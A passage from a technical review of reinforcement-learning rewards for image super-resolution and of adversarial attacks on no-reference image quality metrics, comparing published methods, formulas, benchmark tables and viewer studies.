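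A general model isn't automatically a good judge, though. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OARS*, used a version of Qwen2.5-VL to reward a different network, PSNR rose slightly but MUSIQ and TOPIQ fell. They trained their own judge, COMPASS, on about 19,200 pairs of inputs and outputs. It estimates the quality of the input ($Q_{LR}$) and of the output ($Q_{SR}$), both from 1 to 5, and the fidelity $F$ of the output, from 0 to 1. For a gain in quality $\Delta Q = Q_{SR} - Q_{LR}$, the reward is

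$$R = F\, Q_{LR} + F^{\,Q_{LR}/7}\,\Delta Q$$

When a poor input has a quality of 1.5 and the output has a quality of 4, a fall in fidelity from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the reward by 0.44. When a good input has a quality of 4 and the output has a quality of 4.5, the same fall lowers the reward by 0.87. The formula therefore discourages a network from repainting a picture that was already good. In both cases the first term accounts for most of the drop, so the exponent matters less than its prominence in the formula suggests.

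Zhao and colleagues first trained on photographs with originals, using DISTS to compute fidelity directly, and then on photographs without originals. They also tested simpler rewards on the RealSR photographs.

| Reward | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | MUSIQ | MANIQA | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.71 | 0.3100 | 68.57 | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| $\Delta Q$ alone | 21.38 | 0.3436 | 71.83 | 0.560 | 0.706 |
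| Second term only | 21.89 | 0.3321 | 70.94 | 0.543 | 0.690 |
| Full formula | 22.36 | 0.3095 | 71.41 | 0.528 | 0.680 |

The network rewarded with $\Delta Q$ alone scored highest on all three no-reference metrics, although none of them was in the reward. The printed examples show severe artefacts and content that doesn't match the input, so the drop in PSNR was not just a side effect of greater realism. No-reference metrics share too many biases to serve as the only check, even when they are held out of the reward. Anyone who relied on them here would have judged this network the best of the four.

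The results also depended on the starting weights. Zhao and colleagues got the results in the table by training a small LoRA correction on the original image generator and then adding it to the super-resolution network. When they instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the super-resolution network, PSNR fell to 21.31 dB and LPIPS worsened to 0.333. They suggest that the original generator produces more varied samples and is less prone to reward hacking.

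*RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on human judgement. Annotators ranked 18,796 images in groups of four, with the small input on screen, by how well each matched the input and how plausible it looked. The team then trained Qwen3-VL, a newer relative of Qwen2.5-VL, to reproduce the rankings. Its rankings matched the annotators' on 85% of pairs of test images, about as often as annotators agreed with each other, compared with 61% for MUSIQ. The annotators preferred the outputs of two recent networks to the original in 13% and 14% of comparisons, so FinPercep-RM's rule that the original always ranks first is a reasonable approximation but sometimes wrong.

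Song and colleagues tuned a super-resolution network with this reward plus LPIPS and DeQA-Score, which rewards sharpness and penalises noise. On RealSR, the combination raised MUSIQ from 68.70 to 71.70 and improved LPIPS from 0.338 to 0.320. Without LPIPS, MUSIQ rose to 74.55 but LPIPS worsened to 0.403. Without the human-trained part, MUSIQ reached 73.48, but the pictures had twisted structures and altered content. As in the OARS experiments, the versions with the worst faults had the highest no-reference scores.

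The table shows the evidence for each complete method. The metric results compare a network with and without the reward, and the viewer studies compare whole systems.

| Method | Metrics outside the reward | Viewers |
|---|---|---|
| FinPercep-RM | MUSIQ, MANIQA, LIQE and LPIPS improved | preferred it to the untuned network for realism in 79% of comparisons and for fidelity in 77% |
| RealSR-R1 | MANIQA, CLIP-IQA, TOPIQ and LPIPS improved | 20 people, 75 images: 31% of votes on real photographs and 44% on synthetic ones, among seven systems |
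| OARS | MUSIQ, MANIQA, TOPIQ and LIQE improved, LPIPS hardly changed | 27 experts, 12 images: 48% of votes among four systems, with 28% for the runner-up |
| RefReward-SR | MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA, NIMA, Q-Align and PSNR improved | 15 people, 20 images: won 73% of its comparisons, against 60% for the untuned network |

All four viewer studies favour the new method, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve pictures. The FinPercep-RM paper doesn't give the number of viewers, and the OARS study used very few images. Only the RefReward-SR study included a version of the same network tuned on existing metrics, in that case with DPO. That version won 67% of its comparisons, against 73% for the new method, a small gap for a study with 15 people and 20 images. The evidence that these rewards reduce exploitation therefore comes mainly from full-reference metrics and from examples the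 developers chose to print. Song and colleagues at least chose not to evaluate their network with their own reward model, because the network had trained on it.

### Does a smaller set of actions limit exploitation?

Limiting the outputs a system can produce should, in principle, limit how far it can exploit a metric. *PrismRestore* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among eight restoration actions, such as removing rain or brightening a dark scene, and applies up to six in a row. That allows $8 + 8^2 + \dots + 8^6 = 299{,}592$ sequences, far fewer than the possible outputs of a network trained on a metric loss, which can in principle shift every pixel value separately. A sequence of ready-made actions is very unlikely to produce a faint pattern that happens to suit a metric. It can still over-process a picture, however, and *PrismRestore* chose the settings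 of the eight actions partly by quality score.

A small network picks the actions. GRPO trained it on groups of eight sequences per image, with a reward built from

$$D = 0.45\,N(F) + 0.55\,N(Q)$$

$F$ combines PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and $Q$ combines the no-reference metrics CLIP-IQA, MUSIQ and MANIQA. The function $N$ subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that the measure with the larger scale doesn't dominate. The reward also includes the change in both measures after each step. After training, there is no original to compare with, so the system chooses the final picture using $Q$ alone, stopping as soon as an action fails to raise it.

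On artificially damaged images, PSNR rose from 20.28 dB without reinforcement learning to 21.19 dB with the full system, LPIPS improved from 0.394 to 0.322, and MUSIQ rose from 48.7 to 54.2. All three metrics are in the reward, but PSNR can rise only if the output gets closer to the original, so at least part of the gain is real. On 280 real photographs, the only metric not in the reward was NIQE, which was 5.42 for the underlying network and 5.07 for the full system (lower is better). The main paper has no viewer study.

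These experiments don't test whether the small set of actions limits exploitation. That would require training the same system on $Q$ alone, but the paper's ablations always keep the fidelity metrics in the reward. 4KAgent, a rival system that also chooses among tools, had the best MUSIQ and NIQE scores on the real photographs but left noticeable noise in the example that Yu, Jiang and colleagues print. One picture chosen by a competitor is weak evidence, but it suggests that limiting a system to ready-made tools doesn't make its scores trustworthy.

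Zheng and Zheng (2026), in *Perceptual Weight Space Programming for Diffusion Super-Resolution*, limit changes to the network's weights instead. They propose having a language model, GPT-6 Astra, edit a super-resolution network directly. It would receive the network's code, selected weights and sample outputs, and try up to 1,020 edits. Accepted edits could change at most three layers and fewer than 0.1% of the weights. The method would select edits using a combination of MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, with penalties for artefacts and for departing from the input. MANIQA, NIQE and a study with 30 people would then provide an independent check.

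For this plan, the paper reports that viewers preferred the edited version of one network in 72% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie, against 54% for random edits. The 72% shouldn't count as a finding until the authors clarify whether the study took place. The paper's introduction presents the diffusion tests as an evaluation plan and describes only some experiments on much smaller networks as completed. The description of the human study sets out rules to be settled before recruitment, and the text around the tables never mentions anyone taking part.

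The completed experiments are more informative about exploitation. In one, Zheng and Zheng changed only three numbers, the output biases of a small network, to correct a colour shift in real photographs. The edits could correct the shift, but sometimes the feedback score improved while results on scenes outside the feedback set got worse. This may have been ordinary overfitting to the feedback photographs, not a flaw in the scoring. Either way, a rising score wasn't a reliable sign of better pictures, even with only three adjustable numbers.

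## How are deliberate attacks on quality metrics built?

Researchers attack quality metrics to find out how wrong a score can get. An attack searches directly for weaknesses that a network trained on the metric may not find. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak.

People also have practical reasons to cheat quality metrics. Antsiferova and colleagues note that the search engine Bing has used image quality to help order its results. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which someone replaces two phones' test photographs with perturbed copies before a review platform scores them.

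### Goals and limits

An attacker may want to raise an image's quality score, lower it, or scramble the ranking of a set of images. Raising scores is closest to what an enhancement network trained with a metric loss does.

To scramble a ranking, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, push high scores down and low scores up. For an image $x$ and a change $\delta$, they maximise

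$$S(x)\,\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the metric, and $S(x)$ is −1 if the image originally scored above 50 out of 100 and +1 otherwise. Suppose four images score 30, 45, 55 and 70. Raising every score by 25 leaves the order intact, so the rank correlation between old and new scores is still 1. Moving the lower two up by 25 and the upper two down by 25 gives 55, 70, 30 and 45, and the correlation falls to −0.6. A rank correlation can therefore miss inflation that affects all images equally.

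The perturbation budget, which limits how much an attack may change an image, is harder to choose for a quality metric than for a classifier. A classifier should still recognize a cat in a photograph with visible noise. A quality metric should lower its score when noise becomes visible, so a lower score shows that the attack worked only if the change is invisible, but a higher score for a visibly noisier image is an error.

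### Following the gradient

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is the single step along the gradient's sign from the earlier derivation:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla f(x))$$

To lower the score, the attacker subtracts the second term instead. The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\big)$$

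Clipping keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. If $\varepsilon$ is 4 brightness levels, a pixel value that starts at 120 stays between 116 and 124.

MI-FGSM adds momentum. It replaces the current gradient with a running total,

$$g_t = \nabla f(x_t) + \nu\,g_{t-1}$$

and steps along the sign of $g_t$. Suppose that $\nu = 0.9$ and that one pixel's gradient is 3, then 2, then −1. The running totals are 3, 4.7 and 3.2, so the pixel value keeps rising at the third step, where I-FGSM would have reversed. Momentum makes the search less sensitive to brief fluctuations in the gradient.

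### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that raises the score of almost any image. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, trained one for each of seven metrics. They treated the pattern $p$, which is 256 pixels square, as if it were a network's weights, and adjusted it on 10,000 photographs to lower

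$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{f(x+p)}{a}$$

where $a$ is a constant that puts the metrics on a similar scale. To attack a larger picture, they repeated the pattern like tiles.

On PaQ-2-PiQ, which scores images up to about 100, the pattern achieved on average 70% of the gain of a slow attack that took 1,000 gradient steps on each image, in 0.1% of the time. At the smallest strength, it raised the score by only 4 points, compared with 28 for the slow attack. The pattern came close to the slow attack's gain only at strengths where it was easy to see. The comparison is rough, because the strength setting scaled the pattern's pixel values but limited the slow attack's mean squared error.

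Antsiferova and colleagues describe two other ways to make a universal pattern. An attacker can average the one-step perturbations of many images or train a network to turn random noise into a pattern.

A fixed pattern can work across images, which suggests that the metric's gradients are similar in some way from one image to the next. An enhancement network could easily exploit this because it wouldn't need to adapt its changes to each image.

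### A network that produces the perturbation

A fixed pattern ignores the picture it is added to. For FACPA, Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2023), in *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image Quality Metrics*, instead trained a network $U$ to compute a new perturbation for each image in a single pass:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\tanh(U(x)), \qquad \text{loss} = -f(x')$$

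The tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$, which is set to 10 brightness levels. The table shows how much each attack raised three metrics on images not used in training. VSFA and MDTVSFA are video metrics.

| Attack | Time per image | LinearityIQA | VSFA | MDTVSFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient attack, 1 step | 0.2–0.6 s | 5.9% | 11.7% | 21.3% |
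| Same attack, 10 steps | 1.6–6.0 s | 26.1% | 30.9% | 47.9% |
| Universal pattern | 0.011 s | 22.9% | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| FACPA | 0.015 s | 32.0% | 30.6% | 40.3% |

FACPA may have been allowed larger pixel changes than the iterated attack, whose step size was 0.001. If no step changed a pixel value by more than that, ten steps would change it by less than three brightness levels in total. The table is still good evidence that one set of weights can be trained to raise a metric on images outside the training set.

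This attack network closely resembles an enhancement network with a metric loss.

| | FACPA | Enhancement network with a metric loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a finished image | a small or damaged image |
| Output | the same image, slightly changed | an enhanced image |
| Source of the gradient | the frozen metric | the frozen metric and the ordinary loss |
| Limit on the change | 10 levels for every pixel value | the ordinary loss, which penalises distance from the ground truth |

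The ordinary loss limits changes less strictly than a fixed budget, because a large enough gain in score can outweigh it. In the earlier worked example, the ideal shift was one level per pixel value at a metric weight of 0.0002. If the gradient stays the same, the ideal shift grows in proportion to the weight, so a weight of 0.002 would raise it to ten levels, enough to use FACPA's entire budget. The two networks have different purposes, but their losses contain the same metric term with different weights.

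### Hiding the change in texture

People notice noise in a clear sky much sooner than in leaves or gravel. Jari Korhonen and Junyong You (2022) therefore multiplied the gradient by a map of local activity, as Antsiferova and colleagues describe:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,A \odot \nabla f(x_t)$$

The map $A$ comes from Sobel filters, which measure how sharply brightness changes horizontally and vertically. It is close to zero in smooth areas, so the attack hardly alters them.

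The one-iteration attack IOI, which Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, designed for video, hides a single FGSM step in two ways. It first converts the image into a sum of waves with a Fourier transform and leaves the strongest 5% to 7% of them alone. In photographs these are mostly the broad waves that carry the main shapes. It then scales the rest of the perturbation with a weight map $w$. If $x^p$ is the image after the FGSM step and $H$ keeps only the weaker waves, the published formula simplifies to

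$$x' = x + w \odot \big(H(x^p) - H(x)\big)$$

The weight depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean in a 3-by-3 window. Suppose the largest ratio in an image is 1. A patch of sky with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 1 has a ratio of 0.005, which is below the cut-off of 0.01, so its weight is 0. Leaves with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 40 have a ratio of 0.5, and their weight is the square root of that ratio, 0.71.

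Shumitskaya and colleagues compared IOI with eight earlier attacks on PaQ-2-PiQ, using 12 short videos. They gave every attack one gradient step per frame and tuned each one's strength so that all raised the metric's score by the same amount, about 15% of its range. In 8,220 comparisons by 685 viewers, IOI's videos got a quality score of 2.97, and those from the best of the other attacks got 2.16. If these scores use the usual logistic scale, viewers would prefer IOI's version about 69% of the time. The main results don't include a score for the unaltered videos, so they show that IOI is harder to notice than the other attacks but not that it is invisible. Most of the other attacks did about as well as IOI with 20 steps.

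Taking one step on every frame was also the best use of a fixed amount of computing time. Taking ten steps on every tenth frame requires the same time but raised the average score less, because ten steps raise a frame's score less than ten times as much as one step does.

### Checking invisibility with viewers

Pixel budgets and activity maps only approximate what people notice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, let viewers decide instead. They started from 12 photographs with different kinds of damage and maximised

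$$-D(x, x_0) + \lambda\,\big(f(x) - q_0\big)^2$$

where $x_0$ is the starting image, $q_0$ its rating from people and $D$ a full-reference metric. The square rewards a wrong score in either direction. A larger $\lambda$ generally gives a bigger error and a more visible change, so they made 32 versions of each image with different values of $\lambda$.

Fifteen people saw each version and its starting image for one second each, with half a second of grey in between, and said whether the two looked different. A version passed if they failed to notice a difference 75% of the time. The team kept the passing version with the largest change in score. Repeating this with four no-reference metrics and four choices of $D$ produced 192 such images, and nearly all the pixel changes were smaller than 4 brightness levels.

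On the 12 starting images and their 12 perturbed copies, each metric's rank correlation with human ratings fell from at least 0.9 to between −0.18 and 0.24. BRISQUE, which uses hand-designed statistics, failed along with the deep networks. Twenty-four images is a small sample, but the correlations dropped with all 16 combinations of metrics, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The grey screen between the pictures makes small differences harder to spot than switching directly would.

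Images perturbed to attack one metric mostly didn't work against others. A metric's correlation with human judgments stayed above 0.7 in 47 of 48 tests on images made to attack a different metric.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that their objective has almost the same form as a standard objective for image restoration, which balances closeness to the input against a measure of naturalness. They think a metric that fails under this attack can't serve as that measure. When they dropped $D$ and maximised each metric alone, all four gave higher scores to images with obvious, annoying distortions.

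### Maximum differentiation

Maximum differentiation is older than these attacks and compares two metrics directly. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, look for a pair of images on which one metric, $f_1$, disagrees with itself as much as possible while the other, $f_2$, gives both the same score:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; f_1(x) - f_1(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_2(x) = f_2(y) = f_2(x_0)$$

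The two metrics then swap roles to produce a second pair. Viewers compare the images in each pair, and the better metric is the one whose best and worst images are easier to tell apart. If people see an obvious difference between two images with equal $f_2$ scores, $f_2$ fails to measure something important.

*Maximum Differentiation (MAD) Competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2007) includes a demonstration with SSIM as $f_1$ and mean squared error as $f_2$. All images with the same mean squared error from the original lie on a sphere around it, and the search moves across that sphere to the images with the highest and lowest SSIM.

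To stay on the sphere, each step must leave $f_2$ unchanged. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two metrics, the search removes the part of $g_1$ that would change $f_2$:

$$g = g_1 - \frac{g_2^\top g_1}{g_2^\top g_2}\,g_2$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, with $g_1 = (3, 1)$ and $g_2 = (1, 1)$. The fraction is $4/2 = 2$, so $g = (3,1) - 2\,(1,1) = (1,-1)$. Moving in that direction raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which raises $f_1$ and leaves $f_2$ unchanged.

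This is exact only for tiny steps, because a straight step moves off a curved surface. Antsiferova and colleagues use the method to attack a metric at a fixed mean squared error. They correct each step by moving along $g_2$ until the error is close to its target again. The search also has to start from a distorted copy. The mean squared error is at its minimum at the original, so $g_2$ is zero there and the formula would divide by zero.

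In a group version, several metrics each try to find such pairs against one "defender", whose score stays fixed.

### Attacks that only need scores

A black-box attacker, who cannot see the metric's internals, has to search by trial and error, and random noise alone has little effect on the score. Yang and colleagues found that strong random noise made a classifier fail 92.6% of the time but changed the HyperIQA score by only 2.1 points out of 100.

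Random search does much better, because it keeps the changes that help. Ran and colleagues begin by shifting every pixel value up or down by 3 levels at random. They then replace a few random squares of the perturbation with new random values, score the result with the metric, and keep the new version only if it does better than the old one. In a 512-by-512 image, the squares usually shrink from about 100 pixels wide to about 5 over 10,000 queries. On 50 test images, the rank correlation between viewers' ratings and scores from TReS, a transformer-based metric, fell from 0.91 to −0.28. When pixel values could shift by at most one level, it fell only to 0.60.

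A search without gradients can therefore find faint patterns, given thousands of tries on one image, far more than reinforcement learning usually allows.

Yang and colleagues use a more directed search of up to 8,000 queries. They set a series of target scores, each a little further from the original. For an image that scores 40, the first target might be 40.6. They add fine texture from another photograph, but only along edges and on eye-catching objects, and they keep the change below the level that a model of human vision predicts people would notice. Once a change reaches the target, they combine it with a random second direction to find a smaller change that also works. They move a target closer if it proves too hard to reach and further away if it is easy. The attack lowered the correlation between viewers' scores and those of the metric DBCNN from 0.95 to 0.88 with fixed targets, and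 to 0.40 with adjustable ones.

The abstract gives the drop for DBCNN as 0.6381, which doesn't match the paper's detailed results. Those show a drop of 0.55 on LIVE (artificially damaged photographs) and 0.70 on CLIVE (photographs with real camera faults).

### Borrowing gradients from other metrics

Instead of sending thousands of queries, an attacker can compute a perturbation on metrics whose weights are public and hope that it also fools the target. Earlier attempts mostly failed, as Zhang and colleagues found. SEGA, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, improves the odds by averaging out whatever is peculiar to one metric's gradient. It works as follows:

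1. Make $m$ copies of the image with slight random noise $\sigma u$, and compute the gradient of each of $K$ source metrics on every copy.
2. Average all the gradients:

$$\hat g = \underset{k,\,i}{\text{mean}}\;\nabla f_k\big(x + \sigma u_{k,i}\big)$$

3. Move each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of $\hat g$ to raise the score, or against it to lower the score.
4. Undo the change wherever $\hat g$ is close to zero or a model of human vision predicts that people would notice it.

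The main experiments used three source metrics, ten noisy copies for each and a budget of 0.03, or nearly 8 levels. The amount of noise matters. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the borrowed gradient is at most proportional to

$$L\sigma + \frac{C}{\sigma}$$

where $L$ is how quickly the target's gradient can change and $C$ is the largest disagreement between the source metrics' scores and the target's. With too little noise the second term is large, and with too much the first one is. The bound is lowest at $\sigma = \sqrt{C/L}$. In their experiments, noise of 10 levels worked better than 5 or 25.

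The table gives the rank correlation between the target metric's scores before and after the attack, so a lower value means the attack changed the images' ranking more. It doesn't measure agreement with viewers. For the five rival attacks, the table uses the best result from any single source metric, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have. KonIQ-10k is another set of ordinary photographs.

| Target | CLIVE: SEGA | CLIVE: best rival | KonIQ-10k: SEGA | KonIQ-10k: best rival |
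|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DBCNN | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| LIQE | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

SEGA did best in six of the eight cases. In the other two, a universal pattern fitted to the test images did better, and in one of these, LinearityIQA with KonIQ-10k, so did two other methods. The average change in score ranged from 5 to 22 points out of 100.

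Adding noise strengthened the SEGA attack more than adding source metrics did. Against DBCNN, one source metric without noise gave a correlation of 0.84. Using three metrics without noise lowered it to 0.79, using one with noise lowered it to 0.67, and using three with noise lowered it to 0.57.

The SEGA team judged visibility from metrics and example pictures and did not test it with viewers. SEGA's images had an average SSIM between 0.84 and 0.88 against the originals. Its perturbation budget is also about twice the size of nearly all the changes that passed Zhang and colleagues' viewer test, so some of the perturbations may be visible.

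SEGA took 1.3 seconds per image, compared with 29 to 30 seconds for the two query-based attacks. Random search changed DBCNN's scores by 41 points on average, about four times as much as SEGA did. The attack by Yang and colleagues had a weak effect in this comparison, as the scores before and after it had a correlation of 0.84. This is hard to reconcile with their own results on CLIVE. They report that DBCNN's original scores had a correlation of 0.81 with viewers' ratings. If so, and if the attack changed the scores as little as it did in this comparison, the attacked scores would still have a correlation of at least 0.37 with those ratings, but they report 0.11. The two experiments probably used different settings or different trained copies of DBCNN.

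### What each attacker must know

| Attack | Knowledge of the target metric | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, IOI | its weights | one gradient |
| I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, Korhonen and You | its weights | one gradient per step |
| Universal pattern | its weights, but only during training | adding the pattern |
| FACPA | its weights, but only during training | one pass through a network |
| Viewer-checked attack by Zhang and colleagues | its weights | up to 6,400 gradient steps, then a viewer test |
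| Maximum differentiation | gradients of both metrics | many gradient steps, then a viewer test |
| Random search by Ran and colleagues | its scores | up to 10,000 queries |
| Directed search by Yang and colleagues | its scores | up to 8,000 queries |
| SEGA | its score for the original image | 30 gradients from other metrics |

SEGA needs the original score only to decide whether to push up or down. Someone who just wants higher scores could do without it.

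The attacker needs the metric's weights, which are easy to get in competitions because organisers such as NTIRE's publish them. But the attacker also has to know how the organisers prepare the images before scoring. When Shumitskaya and colleagues resized their attacked videos before scoring them, the IOI attack's gain fell from 14.6% of the metric's range to 1.0%. They say even 1% can matter, because teams sometimes compete over 0.1%.

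## Which no-reference metrics hold up best in published attack tests?

No metric has held up against every attack, and the ranking depends on the attack. In the broadest published comparison, MANIQA had the smallest average score gain, but CLIP-IQA and RankIQA did better against attacks that take several gradient steps. PaQ-2-PiQ and MDTVSFA did best in a later test with tighter limits on visible change.

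### How the Moscow benchmark works

Antsiferova and colleagues ran nine attacks designed to raise the scores of 15 no-reference metrics, 13 for images and two for video. Four attacks follow the sign of the gradient (FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and AMI-FGSM), three add the same pattern to every image, one hides its changes in texture, and one raises the score while holding the mean squared error fixed.

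In practice there were only eight different attacks, because MI-FGSM and AMI-FGSM behaved almost identically. They differ only in their limit on how far each pixel value can change, which AMI-FGSM sets to 1 divided by the image's NIQE score. For an image with a NIQE of 4, that limit is a quarter of the brightness range, or 64 levels. But both attacks took ten steps of one level each, so neither could change a pixel value by more than 10 levels, and their results are nearly identical.

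The test data were 1,000 small photographs, three-frame clips from Vimeo-90k and a Full HD video. The paper's summary gives a total of 3,000 images and one video, although another of its tables lists far more. The team trained the universal patterns on three other image sets.

Metrics have different scales, so the team converted them all to one. They first rescaled each metric so that its scores on unattacked images ran from 0 to 1. Gains were still not comparable, because one metric may give most photographs nearly the same score while another spreads them widely. They therefore trained a small neural network to reshape each metric's distribution of scores to match MDTVSFA's. This works roughly like matching percentiles, so a score higher than 80% of a metric's scores becomes the MDTVSFA score that is higher than 80% of MDTVSFA's. Leaving out this step did not change the order of the metrics.

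The three main measures compare the score before the attack, $f(x_i)$, with the score after it, $f(x'_i)$, over $n$ images:

$$\text{absolute gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(x'_i)-f(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{f(x'_i)-f(x_i)}{f(x_i)+1}$$

$$\text{robustness score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_{10}\frac{\max\{1-f(x'_i),\; f(x_i)\}}{|f(x'_i)-f(x_i)|}$$

The 1 in the second formula prevents division by numbers close to zero. The robustness score compares the largest possible change in a metric's score with the actual change. It is 1 when the actual change is a tenth of the largest possible change, and it falls as the actual change grows.

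If an attack raises an image's score from 0.5 to 0.7, the absolute gain is 0.2 and the relative gain is 0.2/1.5, or about 0.133. The robustness score uses the larger of 0.3 and 0.5, so it is $\log_{10}(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.40$. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the robustness score, used $1-f(x_i)$ in place of $1-f(x'_i)$, which gives the same answer here.

### The results

Every metric's score rose on average. The mean absolute gain ran from 0.104 for MANIQA, about a tenth of the range of its normal scores, to 2.591 for FPR. FPR estimates the features of the undistorted original, and Antsiferova and colleagues suspect that this unusual design makes it easy to attack.

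The table's last four columns show how far four of the attacks shifted each metric's scores, measured as an energy distance. Zero means no shift, and a negative value means the scores fell. Lower is better in every column except the robustness score.

| Metric | Mean absolute gain | Robustness score | Universal pattern | One step (FGSM) | Ten steps (I-FGSM) | Fixed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
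| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.99 | −0.39 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.15 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| HyperIQA | 0.232 | 0.74 | 0.07 | −0.41 | 1.37 | 0.85 |
| MetaIQA | 0.241 | 1.17 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.93 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| KonCept512 | 0.328 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
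| WSP | 0.380 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| TReS | 0.433 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 1.51 | 0.74 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.683 | 0.27 | 1.02 | −0.22 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.31 | 2.05 | 1.47 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.23 | 1.71 | 0.68 | 3.34 | 1.70 |

If $F_0(s)$ is the share of unattacked images that score at most $s$, and $F_1(s)$ is the same share after the attack, the energy distance is

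$$E = \pm\sqrt{2\int \big(F_0(s)-F_1(s)\big)^2\,ds}$$

with a plus sign when the average score rose. Two shares never differ by more than 1, so squaring the difference can only shrink it. It follows that the scores moved by at least $E^2/2$ on average. For MANIQA under I-FGSM that is 0.98, nearly the whole range of its normal scores. For CLIP-IQA it is only 0.35.

### Why the order depends on the attack and the measure

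MANIQA ranks first overall because the universal patterns lowered its scores. It was only 12th of 15 against I-FGSM. CLIP-IQA did best against I-FGSM and the two attacks with momentum, but it was ninth against the attack that held the squared error fixed. RankIQA did best against that attack and the one that hides its changes in texture. Averaged over all five iterated attacks, RankIQA (0.80) and CLIP-IQA (0.82) are nearly tied. The team ran each universal attack at three strengths, so these attacks may also count more than once in the overall averages, which would favour MANIQA further.

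A network trained on a metric falls between the two kinds of attack, because it adapts its changes to each image but uses the same weights for every image. So neither MANIQA's results on universal patterns nor CLIP-IQA's on iterated attacks directly show which metric would be safer as a training loss.

The choice of measure matters because the robustness score averages logarithms, so images whose scores hardly change raise it a lot. Suppose two images both score 0.5 before an attack. If the attack raises one score by 0.001 and the other by 0.6, the mean gain is 0.30 and the robustness score is 1.31. If it raises both by 0.2, the mean gain is only 0.20, but the robustness score drops to 0.40. Universal patterns hardly affected MetaIQA but iterated attacks affected it a lot, which probably explains why it has the best robustness score of all even though its mean gain is more than twice MANIQA's.

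Absolute gain has a different weakness, because falls in score cancel out rises. The Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distributions of scores before and after all the attacks, puts NIMA narrowly ahead of MANIQA, at 0.170 against 0.175.

### Attack settings and visibility

Antsiferova and colleagues used the metrics' default parameters and mostly the same attack settings for every metric. They tuned the training settings for one of the universal patterns by attacking PaQ-2-PiQ, and that pattern raised PaQ-2-PiQ's scores a lot but failed on MANIQA. Settings tuned on MANIQA might have narrowed the gap.

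The one-step results are a clearer case of settings that didn't suit the metric. FGSM lowered HyperIQA's and LinearityIQA's scores, but comparison with the ten-step results shows that this wasn't a sign of robustness. The single step was 10 brightness levels, and the gradient at the starting image is a poor predictor of how the score changes that far away. When Liu, Yang and colleagues took a step about eight times smaller, LinearityIQA was the least stable metric they tested.

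The 10-level budget is also more than twice the size of nearly all the changes that passed Zhang and colleagues' viewer test, so many of the attacked images were probably visibly noisy. The negative values in the table could therefore partly reflect accurate scoring of quality.

The Moscow team used SSIM, PSNR and mean squared error, rather than viewers' ratings, to estimate how much each attack damaged the picture. These measures often don't match what people notice. By those estimates, every metric tested became less robust as the attacks did more damage. HyperIQA's robustness fell the least, and PaQ-2-PiQ's, VSFA's and FPR's fell the most. The team argues that someone cheating in a benchmark might not care about visible damage, and that weaker attacks would succeed less against all metrics without changing the results much. The first point is fair, but HyperIQA's and LinearityIQA's reversals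 make the second doubtful.

### Does cropping or resizing make a metric robust?

The four metrics with the smallest mean gains all crop or shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, which Antsiferova and colleagues describe as a common feature of robust metrics. The pattern isn't reliable, since SPAQ also crops the image but did badly, and MetaIQA and MDTVSFA held up fairly well without cropping or shrinking it.

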